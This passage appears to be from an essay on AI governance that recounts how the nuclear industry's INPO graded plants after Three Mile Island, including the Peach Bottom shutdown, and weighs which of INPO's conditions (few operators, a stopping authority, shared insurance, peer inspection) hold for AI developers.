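American reactors had dozens of owners in 1979, and the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of all of them. That year the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that relies on peer criticism, according to Claims Journal (2010), and reports its inspectors' findings to each plant's chief executive.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* explains why competing nuclear plant owners accepted being graded by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another serious accident at any plant could have led the public and the government to close them all, so every owner had a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. INPO kept its reports from the public but presented the plants' grades to the assembled chief executives, so an executive who would have ignored a critical report had to sit with his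 peers as they learned that his plant ranked last.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania put the system to its hardest test. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the board of its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, a history of the case, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the regulator:

- In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive.
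- In December 1985 they gave the plant their lowest grade. Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low".
- In October 1986 they found a slight improvement.
- On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators slept on duty.
- In September 1987 the inspectors gave it the lowest grade again.

The company's own interviews included reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. In October 1987, nearly seven months into the shutdown, the chief executive in effect asked INPO's team why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

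INPO had found the trouble 27 months before the shutdown but could not make the company correct it. The Commission's complaints had not worked either, but its power to close the plant finally did. By the end of January 1988 the company had accepted full responsibility and hired 29 people from outside. INPO's inspections still mattered, because they showed that the trouble began at headquarters, although the company had tried to blame the operators, much as the Soviet delegation had done in Vienna.

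INPO's method has other limits. In 2002, after more than twenty years of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. But the arrangement has lasted far longer than NASA's reforms did. The regulator and INPO were still working together in May 2026, when they published the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

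### Which of these conditions hold for AI

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered copying INPO for the oil industry. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises why the commission thought INPO had worked. The nuclear industry's reputation depended on its worst members, no plant could run without the government's permission, and the industry had expertise that no government body could match. It also had only 26 owners and 66 sites. The commission expected more difficulty in the oil industry, which has many more companies, more varied technology and more trade secrets.

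Shared insurance helped too, because US law requires every reactor owner to contribute if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. For oil drilling, the commission considered giving inspectors' findings to insurers as well as regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). A bad grade could then have raised a company's premium.

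| Condition | American nuclear power | AI within one country | AI across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Yes | Yes for the most advanced closed models, no for open-weight ones | No |
| One accident harms all | Yes | Probably | Partly |
| An authority that can stop the work | Yes | Partly in the EU, hardly in the United States | No |
| Shared insurance | Yes | No | No |
| Competitors can inspect each other | Yes | Only if they share secrets | Very unlikely |

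The most favourable condition within the United States is that only a handful of developers train the most advanced models. Several of them founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, but it does not grade its members. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could become something like INPO's inspectors if they visited every developer and graded them all on the same scale. But without a regulator to back the evaluators, a developer in Peach Bottom's position could ignore them for years.

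The missing authority is therefore the most serious gap, and requiring a licence to train or test advanced models would fill it. Insurance would be a weaker substitute. Kunreuther and Heal note that an insurer covering only one company has little reason to care about the harm that company does to others, while an insurer covering every company would want them all to take precautions. No AI developer has to join a shared insurance scheme of this kind.

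The more developers there are around the world, the more likely it is that at least one will carry on regardless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes aiming at general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most could not have built an advanced model, but the paper warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If ten developers consider the same dangerous experiment, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 60%.

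Shared reputation is also weaker across borders. After Chernobyl, Western operators could truthfully say that their reactors had a different design. American and Chinese developers could say the same about their agents after an accident in the other's country, but with much less justification, since their agents work in similar ways. The international association that nuclear operators set up after Chernobyl did include both Western and Soviet operators, but it cannot close a plant, and the owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when the accident happened there.

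Governments can still put pressure on foreign developers by withholding something they want, as the European Union did with Lithuania. The EU's AI Office can already restrict a model's access to a market of about 450 million people, wherever its developer is based. This gives companies with European customers a strong reason to improve, but gives none to those that sell only at home or give their models away.

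A careless developer still needs advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. The United States could offer to relax the restrictions for developers that accept inspection. If it used them only to slow competitors down, those competitors might take more risks, as players in the race experiment did when they fell behind.
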